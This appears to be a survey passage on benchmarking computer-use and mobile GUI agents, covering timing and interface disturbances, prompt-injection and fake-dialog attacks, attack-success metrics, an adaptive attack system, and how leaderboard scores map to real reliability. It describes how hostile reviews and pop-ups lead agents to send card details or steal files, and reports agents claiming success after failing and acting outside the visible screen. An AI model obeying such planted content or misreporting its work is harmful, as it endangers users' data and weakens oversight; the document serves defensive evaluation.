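In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play the same games, such as Tetris and Snake, with the clock paused during each decision and with it running. The models read a text description of the game and chose from the legal moves. With the clock paused, GPT-6.1-sol beat a fast decision model called Jev in five of six games. When the clock kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol needed about 19 seconds per move, and Jev needed about half a second.

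Delay hurts an agent's results far more in games than on a hotel website, so the size of this reversal won't carry over to office work, but the same method would work there. A tester could run the same web tasks twice, once with the page frozen while the agent computes its next action and once with the page running, and attribute the difference in results to the delay. None of the four benchmarks above reports such a comparison.

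A running clock also makes the score depend on the speed of the server. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this by advancing the environment by a fixed amount for each token the model generates. Long reasoning still takes up time in the environment, but a slow server doesn't lower the score. This makes comparisons between models fairer, though an ordinary clock is closer to what a user would experience.

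### Which disturbances hurt most

*RealGUINoise* found that timing disturbances did the most harm and changes in appearance the least, whereas Liu, Da and colleagues found in AndroidReality that changes in appearance did the most harm. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers' categories include different disturbances.

*RealGUINoise* classifies incoming calls and notifications under timing, while AndroidReality classifies notifications as interruptions. Both benchmarks found these events very harmful, but each included them in only about five tasks.

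"Appearance" covers an equally mixed set of changes. In *RealGUINoise*, it includes many changes of style, such as a different font, a text shadow or closer letter spacing. AndroidReality's appearance group has more changes that move the buttons, such as a rotated screen or a more compact display. Other results suggest that the distinction between style and layout matters. In *AgentHijack*, red stars and subtitles each lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by about one point. Gong and colleagues found that dark mode made no difference on average, but turning a tablet sideways did.

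The two studies also tested different agents. Liu, Da and colleagues tested open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which often tapped where a button would normally have been. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may rely less on remembered positions, but this is a guess because no agent appears in both studies. The type of grounding is a less likely explanation, because in *RealGUINoise* agents that predict coordinates lost relatively little performance when the interface's appearance changed, while several that pick elements lost more.

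In tests by Bai and colleagues, all eight models did worst with the double-click rule, so a large effect can hold across agents. Smaller differences varied between agents. Pop-ups lowered GPT-5.2's score by nine points more than a distorted layout did, while Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with the distorted layout.

The strength of the disturbance and the step limit probably matter more. Suppose a task takes seven actions and each action fails 35% of the time. An agent that repeats failed actions would finish within ten steps only 51% of the time, but within 20 steps more than 99% of the time. *RealGUINoise* allows ten steps, which leaves few to recover from any delay. AndroidReality allows twenty times as many steps as a person needs, and it drops only 8% of actions.

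The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of interface changes by effect, even within one benchmark. Changes in appearance had the smallest effect on Pass@3 in *RealGUINoise* but the largest on the action difference rate. Agents apparently took very different routes when a page looked different but still reached the goal in at least one of three attempts. Changes in appearance might have seemed more harmful if agents had been scored on a single run, as in AndroidReality.

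AndroidReality also tests each task under only one disturbance, and *RealGUINoise* appears to do the same. A group of disturbances can then look harmful because its tasks happen to be fragile. Bai and colleagues ruled this out by running every task under every disturbance. They found that distorted layouts and failed actions each lowered scores by about eight points, but they had set actions to fail 35% of the time. At AndroidReality's 8% rate, failed actions would presumably have looked much less harmful, and appearance disturbances would have been clearly worse in their study too.

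## Hostile content on the screen

An attacker can choose the content on the screen, keep whatever works, and rewrite it once a developer adds a defence. An agent's average result under accidental disturbances therefore gives no upper bound on the risk from attack.

Suppose a tester shows an agent 20 messages. Nineteen of them each mislead it 2% of the time, and one misleads it 90% of the time. The average is 6.4%, which is a fair forecast if the messages turn up at random, but an attacker who has tried all 20 will send only the one that works 90% of the time. An attack can also fail most of the time and still be useful to the attacker. If a hostile hotel review takes over one agent in a hundred and 1,000 agents read it, about ten will do what the attacker wants.

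### Three kinds of hostile content

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads during a task, such as a review, an email or a file name. Language models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from other text, so an agent may treat a stranger's comment as part of its task. An attacker who can post a review doesn't need access to the user's phone.

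Deceptive interface elements imitate something the user would trust, such as a system warning. They are harder to plant than text. On Android, an app needs a special permission to draw over other apps, so *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fake dialogs only inside apps that the attacker had modified, such as an unofficial version without ads. Altered images can also take control of agents, even when the changes are too small for people to see, according to earlier work cited in *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025).

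Dark patterns are commercial designs that steer people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. For example, a hotel's booking page might have the box for travel insurance already ticked. A useful test therefore has to check whether the agent bought insurance as well as whether it booked the right dates, and compare the results with those on a page where the box starts unticked.

*RealGUINoise* lists three interactive web benchmarks for such designs: SusBench with nine types, TrickyArena with 14 and WebDecept with seven. According to that list, all three score harmful behaviour, but only TrickyArena and WebDecept also score whether the agent completes its task. Without a completion score, an agent that gets lost before the checkout looks resistant because it never buys the insurance.

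Harmful requests from the user are a separate problem, because the agent should refuse them, whereas it should ignore hostile content on the screen and finish the user's task. An agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests but be useless for anything else. Some benchmarks test both. Harmful instructions make up 24 of the 110 cases in GhostEI-Bench. *RiOSWorld*, by Yang, Shao and colleagues, builds 492 desktop tasks on OSWorld's environment, and in 238 of them the risk starts with the user.

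### Measuring an attack

Three measures describe what happens when an agent meets hostile content:

- The attempt rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal.
- The attack success rate is the share in which it achieves that goal.
- Task success under attack is the share in which it still completes the user's task.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs of the hotel task, a review tells the agent to send the user's card details to a stranger. In 60 runs, the agent leaves its task to look for the card details, and in 15 it sends them. The attempt rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 15%. Task success under attack could be high or low, because an agent can send the card details and still move the booking.

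Now suppose that in 20 of the 100 runs, the agent never opened the page with the review. Among the 80 runs that did reach it, the attempt rate is 75% and the attack success rate is about 19%. The overall result has three parts:

attack success = share that reach the content × share of those that try to obey × share of those that finish

0.15 = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.25

An attack succeeds only if the agent reaches the hostile content, is fooled by it, and finishes what the attacker asked. Only the second step measures resistance. A weak agent can look safe because it gets lost on the way to the hostile content or can't find the card details the attacker wants. If a better model is fooled just as often, 75% of the time, but reaches every page and finishes 90% of the attacks it starts, its attack success rate will be 68% (1 × 0.75 × 0.90).

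Papers differ in which of these shares they report. Some count any deviation as a successful attack, and some leave out runs in which the agent never reached the hostile content. Depending on the paper, the same 100 runs could give an attack success rate of 15%, 19%, 60% or 75%.

### Desktops and websites

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures how often attacks on web agents succeed partly and how often they succeed completely. Simple injections written by people partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence".

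*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that start on a website and do damage on the user's own computer. The user asks for help with something like installing a program, and the agent looks for instructions on a copy of a forum, a chat service or a file-sharing site. The attacker has posted hostile text there, and can write only where the site normally accepts text. Nine user tasks, 24 attack goals and four combinations of wording give 864 examples. The hostile text follows a fixed pattern, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal.

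For the main results, the control program took each agent straight to the page with the hostile text, so an agent couldn't avoid an attack by failing to find the page. GPT-4o tried to carry out 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 64.4% and completed 42.9%. The gap between attempts and completions was widest for stealing files, which takes several steps, while deleting a file may take a single command. On the forum, GPT-4o tried to steal files in 88% of the examples and never succeeded.

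An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. This is Pass@3 applied to attacks, which makes sense when the attacker can keep trying but gives higher success rates than a single run.

Liao and colleagues then had agents start from the beginning of the task and find the page themselves. They inspected the outcomes by hand, which makes it possible to calculate the three parts of the attack success rate:

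| Agent | Reached the hostile text | Then tried to obey | Then finished | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 were about equally easy to fool once they saw the hostile text. Opus 4.5 carried out more attacks because it nearly always found the page and finished what it started. Opus 4.6 was even more capable, but it recognised half of the attacks and returned to the user's task. Its attack success rate was the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which more often failed to find the page or finish the attack.

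These rates are high partly because the 50 tasks were those where attacks had worked best in the main test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out all 50 attacks when it started on the right page, compared with 42.9% of the full set. The 83% for Opus 4.5 is therefore not an estimate for a typical attack. The test used a single pattern of hostile text, so it can't show whether the improvement in Opus 4.6 would extend to attacks with a different pattern.

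OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks the user to confirm critical actions and warns of suspected injections, had the lowest attack success rate in the main test, at 7.6%. When the researchers imitated an inattentive user by approving every request, the rate rose to 30.9%. Much of Operator's protection therefore depended on the user paying attention. The best of the separate programs for detecting injections caught only 30% on the 50 high-risk tasks.

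RiOSWorld covers a wider range of hostile content, including pop-ups and phishing (fake emails or websites that collect passwords). Its creators fixed the content in advance, though some of it appears only partway through the task. A language model judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it intended to do something risky, and a program checks whether a defined event, such as a click on the pop-up, took place. Ten models, all of them now old, had these average rates:

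| Hostile content | Intended the risky action | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing website | 99.2% | 83.7% |
| Phishing email | 95.8% | 41.0% |
| Pop-up or advertisement | 90.3% | 57.2% |
| Misleading text | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| Request for account details | 84.9% | 20.5% |

Yang, Shao and colleagues ran candidate tasks several times, mostly kept those that often triggered the risk, and made some risks easier to trigger. These choices make the benchmark better at exposing weaknesses, but its rates are a poor guide to how often agents trigger such risks in normal use.

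The two columns also come from different judges, so the second isn't a subset of the first. Llama 3.2 intended to click on pop-ups in 66.3% of tasks but clicked on them in 72.0%. Some clicks may have been accidents, or the language model judging intent may have missed some cases.

### Phones

AgentHazard is a benchmark with 122 live tasks based on AndroidWorld. Liu, Ye and colleagues (*Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*, 2025) replaced text that a stranger could have written, such as the title of a post or a file name, with hostile text about ten tokens long. A program makes the change in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. The hostile text is meant to make the agent tap a particular element or declare the task finished. The misleading rate is the share of runs in which the agent does so, even if it later recovers.

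On average, the text misled agents in 42.0% of runs. Three of the 13 combinations of agent and model show how the measures differ:

| Agent | Tasks solved, clean | Tasks solved, attacked | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A with GPT-4o | 47.4% | 18.9% | 50.5% |
| AutoDroid with GPT-4o mini | 5.3% | 7.4% | 32.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 55.3% | 52.4% | 8.8% |

AutoDroid's success rate didn't fall because it was already very low, but the hostile text misled the agent in a third of runs. UI-TARS-1.5 solved the most tasks and was the hardest to mislead. Liu, Ye and colleagues suggest that training on interfaces made it more resistant.

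Results from GhostEI-Bench cast doubt on how far that resistance extends. In 75 of its cases, a helper app shows a pop-up or fake text message with fixed content when the agent takes a specified action, such as opening an app. A language model then judges from the record of the run whether the agent followed the attacker's plan fully, partly or not at all.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B followed the plan at least partly in 47% of cases, excluding those it failed for unrelated reasons. The two papers may have tested different versions of UI-TARS-1.5, and the GhostEI-Bench score also includes harmful requests from users. Still, resistance to a short piece of text probably doesn't guarantee resistance to a pop-up.

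GPT-5 completed the most tasks in GhostEI-Bench and had by far the lowest vulnerability score, at 16.4% compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily easier to attack. But capability alone doesn't make an agent safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest ordinary failures, yet it was vulnerable in 40% of the remaining cases.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, separate resistance from incompetence more carefully. They placed fixed hostile instructions in 142 tasks, in content such as emails, posts, web pages and calendar entries. A program checks the phone's final state, for example whether an email went to the attacker's address, and a language model judges the unclear cases. Each run gets one of five labels:

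- *Executed*: the agent carried out the whole attack.
- *Partial*: it carried out part of the attack.
- *Defended*: it resisted and completed the user's task.
- *Stalled*: it resisted but didn't complete the task.
- *Run failed*: it never reached the hostile content.

The attack success rate counts both full and partial attacks and leaves out runs that never reached the content:

| Model | Never reached it | Full attacks | Partial attacks | Attack success |
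|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 76 | 11 | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 40 | 17 | 47.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 39 | 8 | 44.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 29 | 7 | 40.4% |

Calculated over all 142 tasks, MAI-UI-8B's rate would have been only 25%. Even the corrected figure may make the agent look better than it is, because the 89 tasks in which it found the hostile content were probably the simpler ones. A stricter comparison would use only the tasks in which every agent reached the content.

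How partial attacks are counted also affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher attack success rate than GUI-Owl, but it carried out a smaller share of attacks in full (33% versus 37%). The difference between a partial and a full attack would probably matter to a user whose data the agent copied but didn't send, while a developer looking for weaknesses would count both as failures.

Telling Qwen3.5-397B to distrust content on the screen reduced the number of attacks it fully or partially carried out from 64 to 47. It completed only two more tasks safely, while the number of stalled runs rose from two to 20. In most of the runs that the instruction protected, the model avoided the harm but did not complete the user's task.

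Having a model write out its reasoning before each action did not clearly protect it. Gemini 3 Flash carried out 57 full attacks with reasoning and 58 without, but more partial attacks with reasoning. In GhostEI-Bench, reasoning left Gemini 2.5 Pro's vulnerability at 40% and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 55% to 60%. Asking a model to review its own actions worked somewhat better in that benchmark, lowering GPT-4o's vulnerability from 55% to 49%.

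### Attackers that adapt

All the attacks above use content that the researchers wrote before the agent started. MobileProbe instead watches what the agent does and changes the attack. Jin and colleagues built 83 attacks on long phone tasks, 44 with hostile text and 39 with fake dialogs. Each attack goes through three stages:

1. The agent performs the task without an attack, and the system picks a page on its route where hostile content could affect an important decision.
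2. A language model writes several versions of the content to suit that page.
3. The system tries the best versions on the agent, studies how it responded and rewrites them, until one works or it has used up a budget of 15 evaluations.

Choosing the page separately for each agent makes the test fairer. When a security researcher picked one page for all agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached the hostile content in 13.3% of tasks, and the much smaller GUI-Owl-1.5-8B never reached it in 22.9%. With pages chosen from each agent's own route, these rates were 4.8% and 6.0%. Agents still missed the content in some tasks because they don't always take the same route twice.

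Jin and colleagues then compared different ways of writing the content, always on the pages that MobileProbe had chosen:

| How the attack content was written | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Templates from AgentHazard and GhostEI-Bench | 6.8% | 34.5% |
| One attempt by a language model | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| PAIR, an older adaptive method | 56.6% | 77.5% |
| MobileProbe | 85.1% | 85.1% |

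Gemini and GUI-Owl were equally vulnerable to an attacker that adapted, but Gemini resisted nearly all the template attacks, so a test using only the templates would have made it look much safer than GUI-Owl. A low score on a published set of attacks may mean only that those attacks no longer work.

Part of the increase comes from making more attempts. If every template attack had an independent 6.8% chance of working on Gemini, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 65% of tasks (1 − 0.932¹⁵). The true figure would probably be lower, because some tasks are harder to attack and repeating a failed template on them would achieve little. The quality of the rewriting also matters, since PAIR did much worse than MobileProbe with the same budget.

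MobileProbe also has advantages that most attackers lack. It has access to the agent's run of the exact task that the user will request, and it gets feedback after every attempt on whether the attack worked. A real attacker would have to guess the task, but could rehearse common ones on their own copy of a public agent. The 85% therefore doesn't predict how often attacks succeed in everyday use. Nor is it an upper limit, since a better search or a larger budget might make attacks succeed on the remaining tasks.

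The scoring favours the attacker in two ways. For fake dialogs, one tap on "Accept" counts as success, whatever would have happened next. For text attacks meant to stop the user's task, the program checks whether the agent failed it. GUI-Owl failed 73.5% of tasks with no attack, so unless another check excludes ordinary failures, some of them count as successful attacks.

Attacks that steal or alter data can succeed without disturbing the user's task. On tasks the agents could complete without interference, Gemini still finished the task in 68% of these successful attacks, and GUI-Owl in 46%. Users of Gemini, the more capable agent, would therefore see signs that something had gone wrong less often.

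### What recorded screens can show

A stored screenshot is enough to test whether hostile content distracts an agent. *Caution for the Environment* tested this with pop-ups and chat messages. The recorded part of AgentHazard has more than 3,000 scenarios from commercial apps such as YouTube and Spotify. Each scenario needs only one action, so Liu, Ye and colleagues could compare many models and attacks without running the apps. The hostile text misled GPT-4o in 53.9% of scenarios, GPT-5 in 17.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 13.7%.

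The large number of scenarios also allows a comparison of attacks with different aims. Text that told GPT-4o to declare the task finished worked 67.8% of the time, and text that told it to click somewhere worked 37.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable to the click instruction, which worked 22.8% of the time, than to the instruction to declare the task finished, which worked 6.0% of the time. A benchmark with only one of these attacks would give a misleading comparison of the two models.

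Tests on recorded screens can show that hostile text causes errors the attacker didn't intend. When Claude Sonnet 4 received both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, hostile text lowered its success rate by 19.4 points but led it to the attacker's chosen action in only 11.3% of scenarios. At least eight points of the drop therefore came from other wrong actions.

A recording can't show whether harm follows. If the agent taps "Cancel booking" because a review told it to, the hotel's app may ask for confirmation, and the agent may notice the mistake. It may also confirm and lose the room. Only a live run can distinguish these outcomes, and even live benchmarks stop at different points:

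| Benchmark | Hostile content | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard, recorded | Fixed | One chosen wrong action on one screen |
| AgentHazard, live | Fixed | The same action during a task, even if the agent recovers |
| RiOSWorld | Fixed | A defined event, such as opening a phishing page |
| GhostEI-Bench | Fixed, timed by the agent's actions | Following the attacker's plan fully or partly |
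| MobileWorldSafety | Fixed | Harm in the phone's final state, or part of the attack |
| WASP | Written by hand | The attacker's whole goal, with partial success reported separately |
| RedTeamCUA | Fixed | The attacker's whole goal, in any of three runs |
| MobileProbe | Adapted to the agent | Harm in the phone's final state, or one tap on a fake dialog |

A live environment can also leave out the last step of an action. In GhostEI-Bench, the "send" and "submit" buttons do nothing. This keeps the test safe, but a run can show only that the agent pressed them. RedTeamCUA lets the agent delete real files, but on a virtual machine that the researchers can restore afterwards.

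## How far benchmark scores predict reliability in real use

By August 2026, the best agents solved well over 80% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with about 72% for people in the original study. A high OSWorld score doesn't mean an agent will succeed as often at work. Leading models finish fewer than half of the workflows in a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and few benchmarks measure how often something interrupts an agent in everyday use.

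### Leading scores on short tasks

In June, R&D World (2026) compiled developers' own scores on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of OSWorld. Claude Fable 5 solved 85.0% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 83.4% and GPT-5.5 solved 78.7%. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the maintainers' official results, listed Fable 5 at 86.0% and Intelligence-Indeed Agent in first place at 90.2%. Developers have since released newer models, including the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

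Scores this high don't distinguish agents well. Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a single run of about 360 tasks, so its margin of error is roughly 3.6 points either way. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, and those errors probably cause some of the remaining failures. High scores on AndroidWorld have the same limitation. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says the benchmark has reached a "saturation point" for specialized agents on simpler single-app tasks.

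### Full completion and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test agents on longer work. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark. To file an expense claim in one workflow, the agent has to read the rules in a PDF, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and look up employee details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the task.

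Each task in the benchmark has about 27 checkpoints, and there are two main scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. At release, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

Results reported by August ranged from 62% to 73%. These are partial scores, so they should be compared with 54.8%; comparing them with 20.6% would exaggerate the improvement. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, wrote that an agent called Sai could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human intervention. The article compares Sai's 73% with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.57% for Claude Opus 5. Both of those are partial scores, so Sai's almost certainly is too.

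Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, publishes both scores side by side. The last column below is calculated from them and shows the average partial score on the tasks that the agent didn't finish:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Partial score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | 49% |
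| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Full completion has more than doubled since the benchmark's release, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at its maximum effort setting, at 44.33% and 31.43%, with no explanation for the difference. The run with the higher score may have left out some tasks, because 44.33% matches 43 tasks out of 97 but no whole number of tasks out of 108.

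Results from different developers are also hard to compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with a partial score of 77.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 72.6%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, while Astra's score comes from the subset of tasks that work without internet access. On that subset, Opus 5 scored 70.2%, 2.4 points below Astra.

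A partial score can overstate how useful an agent is. An expense claim that passes 60% of its checkpoints may still have the wrong amount or a missing receipt, and the employee has to find the error. Longer workflows give the agent more chances to make such a mistake. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed a workflow that takes people more than 163 minutes.

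Some of the failures involve the same disturbances as robustness tests. In ten of the workflows, new information arrives while the agent is working, and in six the screen keeps changing. In a booking task, a pop-up moves around the page, so the agent clicks where its "close" button used to be. In a purchasing task, chat messages change the budget and the approved vendor, but agents often continue with the old rules. Agents spent less than 7% of their activity on noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

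### What subgoals reveal

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and most subgoals depend on earlier ones. People labeled each step of sample runs with the subgoal it was for, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the agents' runs in the same way. An agent passes a task if it completes every feasible subgoal.

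The paper's abstract compares Claude Opus 5's score of 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld, a gap of about eight points. But R&D World lists 83.4% as the score for a different model, Opus 4.8, which had the highest score of any model on OSWorld-Pro, at 77.7%. The gap for Opus 4.8 is therefore about six points.

MiniMax M3, a model with openly available weights, scored 75.2% on OSWorld, only eight points below Opus 4.8, but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, almost 49 points below. Anyone comparing the two models by their OSWorld scores would have badly underestimated the difference between them on OSWorld-Pro tasks.

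MiniMax M3 did worst on the 79 tasks that use unfamiliar versions of Linux or unusual desktops, solving 10.1%. These tasks aren't paired with the same tasks on an ordinary desktop, so they may be harder for other reasons. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.5% of them, a higher share than in either of the other two categories, which suggests that the unfamiliar desktops contributed to MiniMax M3's low score. Wang and colleagues suspect that models see few such desktops in training.

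A check of the final state would give the same zero to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth. The subgoals show where each agent went wrong and how it got there:

- *Which actions fail.* Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress towards a subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. MiniMax M3 often missed basic targets, such as the button that closes a window.
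- *How directly an agent works.* GPT-5.6 Sol took 4.9 steps per completed subgoal and MiniMax M3 took 21.2. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions.
- *When it gives up.* Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on subgoals that were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

The last measure is especially useful for robustness, because an update can remove a menu option on a real computer too. An agent that keeps looking for it wastes time and has more chances to change something else by mistake.

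The judge matched people's verdicts on whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, almost as often as a second person did (95.6%). On whether a single step made progress, it scored 74.7, compared with 94.1 for people, so the percentages for clicks are less certain than the completion rates. If its errors about subgoals were independent, the judge would be right about every subgoal in only about 57% of tasks (0.941^9.2 ≈ 0.57), though clustering of errors probably makes the true figure higher.

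### Tasks and verdicts from users

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks supplied by its users, whereas researchers wrote or selected the tasks in the benchmarks above. A user picks Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop (for example, by uploading a file or opening a website), and types a request. Two anonymous agents then attempt it on identical virtual machines. The user watches recordings of both attempts, marks each as correct or incorrect, and chooses the better one or declares a tie.

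After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents, nearly all of them from 2025. They turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two agents have ratings *E_A* and *E_B*, the expected share of comparisons that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 led with 1167 points and OpenAI's Operator had 1064, so users should prefer Claude in about 64% of comparisons.

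Wang and colleagues report striking ranking reversals compared with fixed benchmarks, but the evidence is mixed. Of the five agents they compared, only the middle three changed places. Claude Sonnet 4 came first in both the Arena and OSWorld, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last in every ranking.

CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as use the screen, is a stronger example. Its developers reported a record 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified. In the Arena, it came fifth, and users marked 41.8% of its attempts as correct, compared with 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. It did well on technical requests but often chose code for tasks that were easier on the screen. When the code failed, the recording didn't show why. Its exact rank is uncertain with only 110 votes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point fall from its OSWorld score.

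Users' requests differ from benchmark instructions in ways that could cause such a fall. They averaged about 17 words, and many left out details or had no single right answer. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Correctness influenced users' choices most, while speed and the number of steps had no consistent effect.

The Arena is closer to real use than a fixed benchmark is, but it still differs from real use. Of the 1,058 participants, 821 were paid, and they may have chosen different tasks from those they would give an agent at work. Participants also judged what they could see in a recording, so they could have missed a file that the agent had changed in the background.

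### From a score to a reliability claim

Judging an agent's reliability from a benchmark score requires knowing how closely the benchmark's tasks resemble the user's, how often something disrupts them, whether the agent succeeds consistently when it repeats a task, how serious failures are, and who checks the work.

People can't easily judge from their own experience whether their tasks will be as hard for an agent as a benchmark's. Agents often can't close a moving pop-up, for example, which a person can do without thinking. In OSWorld 2.0, 44% of the workflows that take people under half an hour were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. These percentages are rough, since they could come from as few as nine workflows. A company would learn more from running an agent on 50 of its own past tasks than from a difference of a few points on a leaderboard.

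Suppose an agent completes 95% of such tasks when nothing interrupts it and 75% when something does. If *f* is the share of tasks with an interruption, and interruptions are equally likely in easy and hard tasks, then

overall success = (1 − f) × S₀ + f × S₁

If one task in five has an interruption, the agent completes 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% of tasks. The table shows how the answer changes with the frequency, and adds a second agent that completes 92% of tasks without an interruption and 88% with one:

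| Tasks with an interruption | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 92% |
| 5% | 94% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 91% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 85% | 90% |
| All | 75% | 88% |

The first agent is better if interruptions occur in fewer than about 19% of tasks, and the second is better if they are more common. Choosing between them requires an estimate of how often interruptions occur, even if *S₀* and *S₁* are measured perfectly.

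The chance of an interruption also depends on the length of the task. If a ten-step task has a 20% chance of being interrupted, the chance at each step is about 2.2%. At that rate, a 100-step task has an 89% chance of at least one interruption. The first agent's success rate would then be about 77%, even if the longer task were no harder in other ways and several interruptions did no more harm than one.

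Few benchmarks measure how often disturbances occur in everyday use, because their designers choose the frequency. AnTrap, for example, puts a trap in every scored run. This makes good use of testing time, but the disturbed score then estimates *S₁* rather than success in everyday use. In OSWorld 2.0, new information arrives during 9.3% of the workflows, a share its designers also chose. GUI-Robust comes closer to measuring the real frequency, because the anomalies in 3.8% of its tasks occurred naturally, but that share may depend on which recordings the researchers kept.

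A rough estimate of the interruption rate would often be enough. If a company watched 100 ordinary tasks and saw interruptions in 20, the true rate would probably be between 12% and 28%, which would put the first agent's overall success rate between 89% and 93%.

An agent with a 91% success rate also fails regularly. If it gets a different task every working day for four weeks, and the results are independent, it has only about a 15% chance of completing all 20 (0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.15). With the same task every day, the chance could be much higher or much lower, because agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

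### Costly errors and supervision

An agent that fails to move a hotel booking wastes a few minutes of its user's time, while one that cancels the booking may lose the user the price of the room. The success rate counts each as one failure. It can also count a harmful run as a success. In one OSWorld 2.0 workflow, an agent published a project's code as requested but leaked a secret access key stored in it. In another, an agent downloaded 372 MB of audio files onto a computer with about 398 MB of free space and filled the disk.

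Task scores can be similar for agents that cause very different amounts of harm. OpenAI tested models on computer tasks that it had selected because they tend to provoke bad behaviour:

| Model | Rate on OpenAI's safety test (lower is better) | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
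| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score on the OSWorld 2.0 subset was only seven points below GPT-6 Astra's, but its rate on the safety test was nine times as high. OpenAI designed the safety test and its model ranked first, so an independent test would be better evidence for the ranking. The rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

Rare accidents are hard to measure with OSWorld 2.0 because it has only 108 workflows. If an agent completes all of them without causing serious harm, its true rate of serious accidents could still be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level, or 27 per 1,000 tasks.

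Supervision reduces the number of errors that cause damage. If the first agent completes 91% of tasks and a person catches 80% of its failures in time, only 1.8% of tasks end in an uncaught failure. The 80% is an assumption, and several findings suggest it is hard to achieve. Agents often report success when they have failed, and four times as many attacks succeeded against Operator when its simulated user approved every request. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the workflows, so someone watching the screen would have missed part of what they did.

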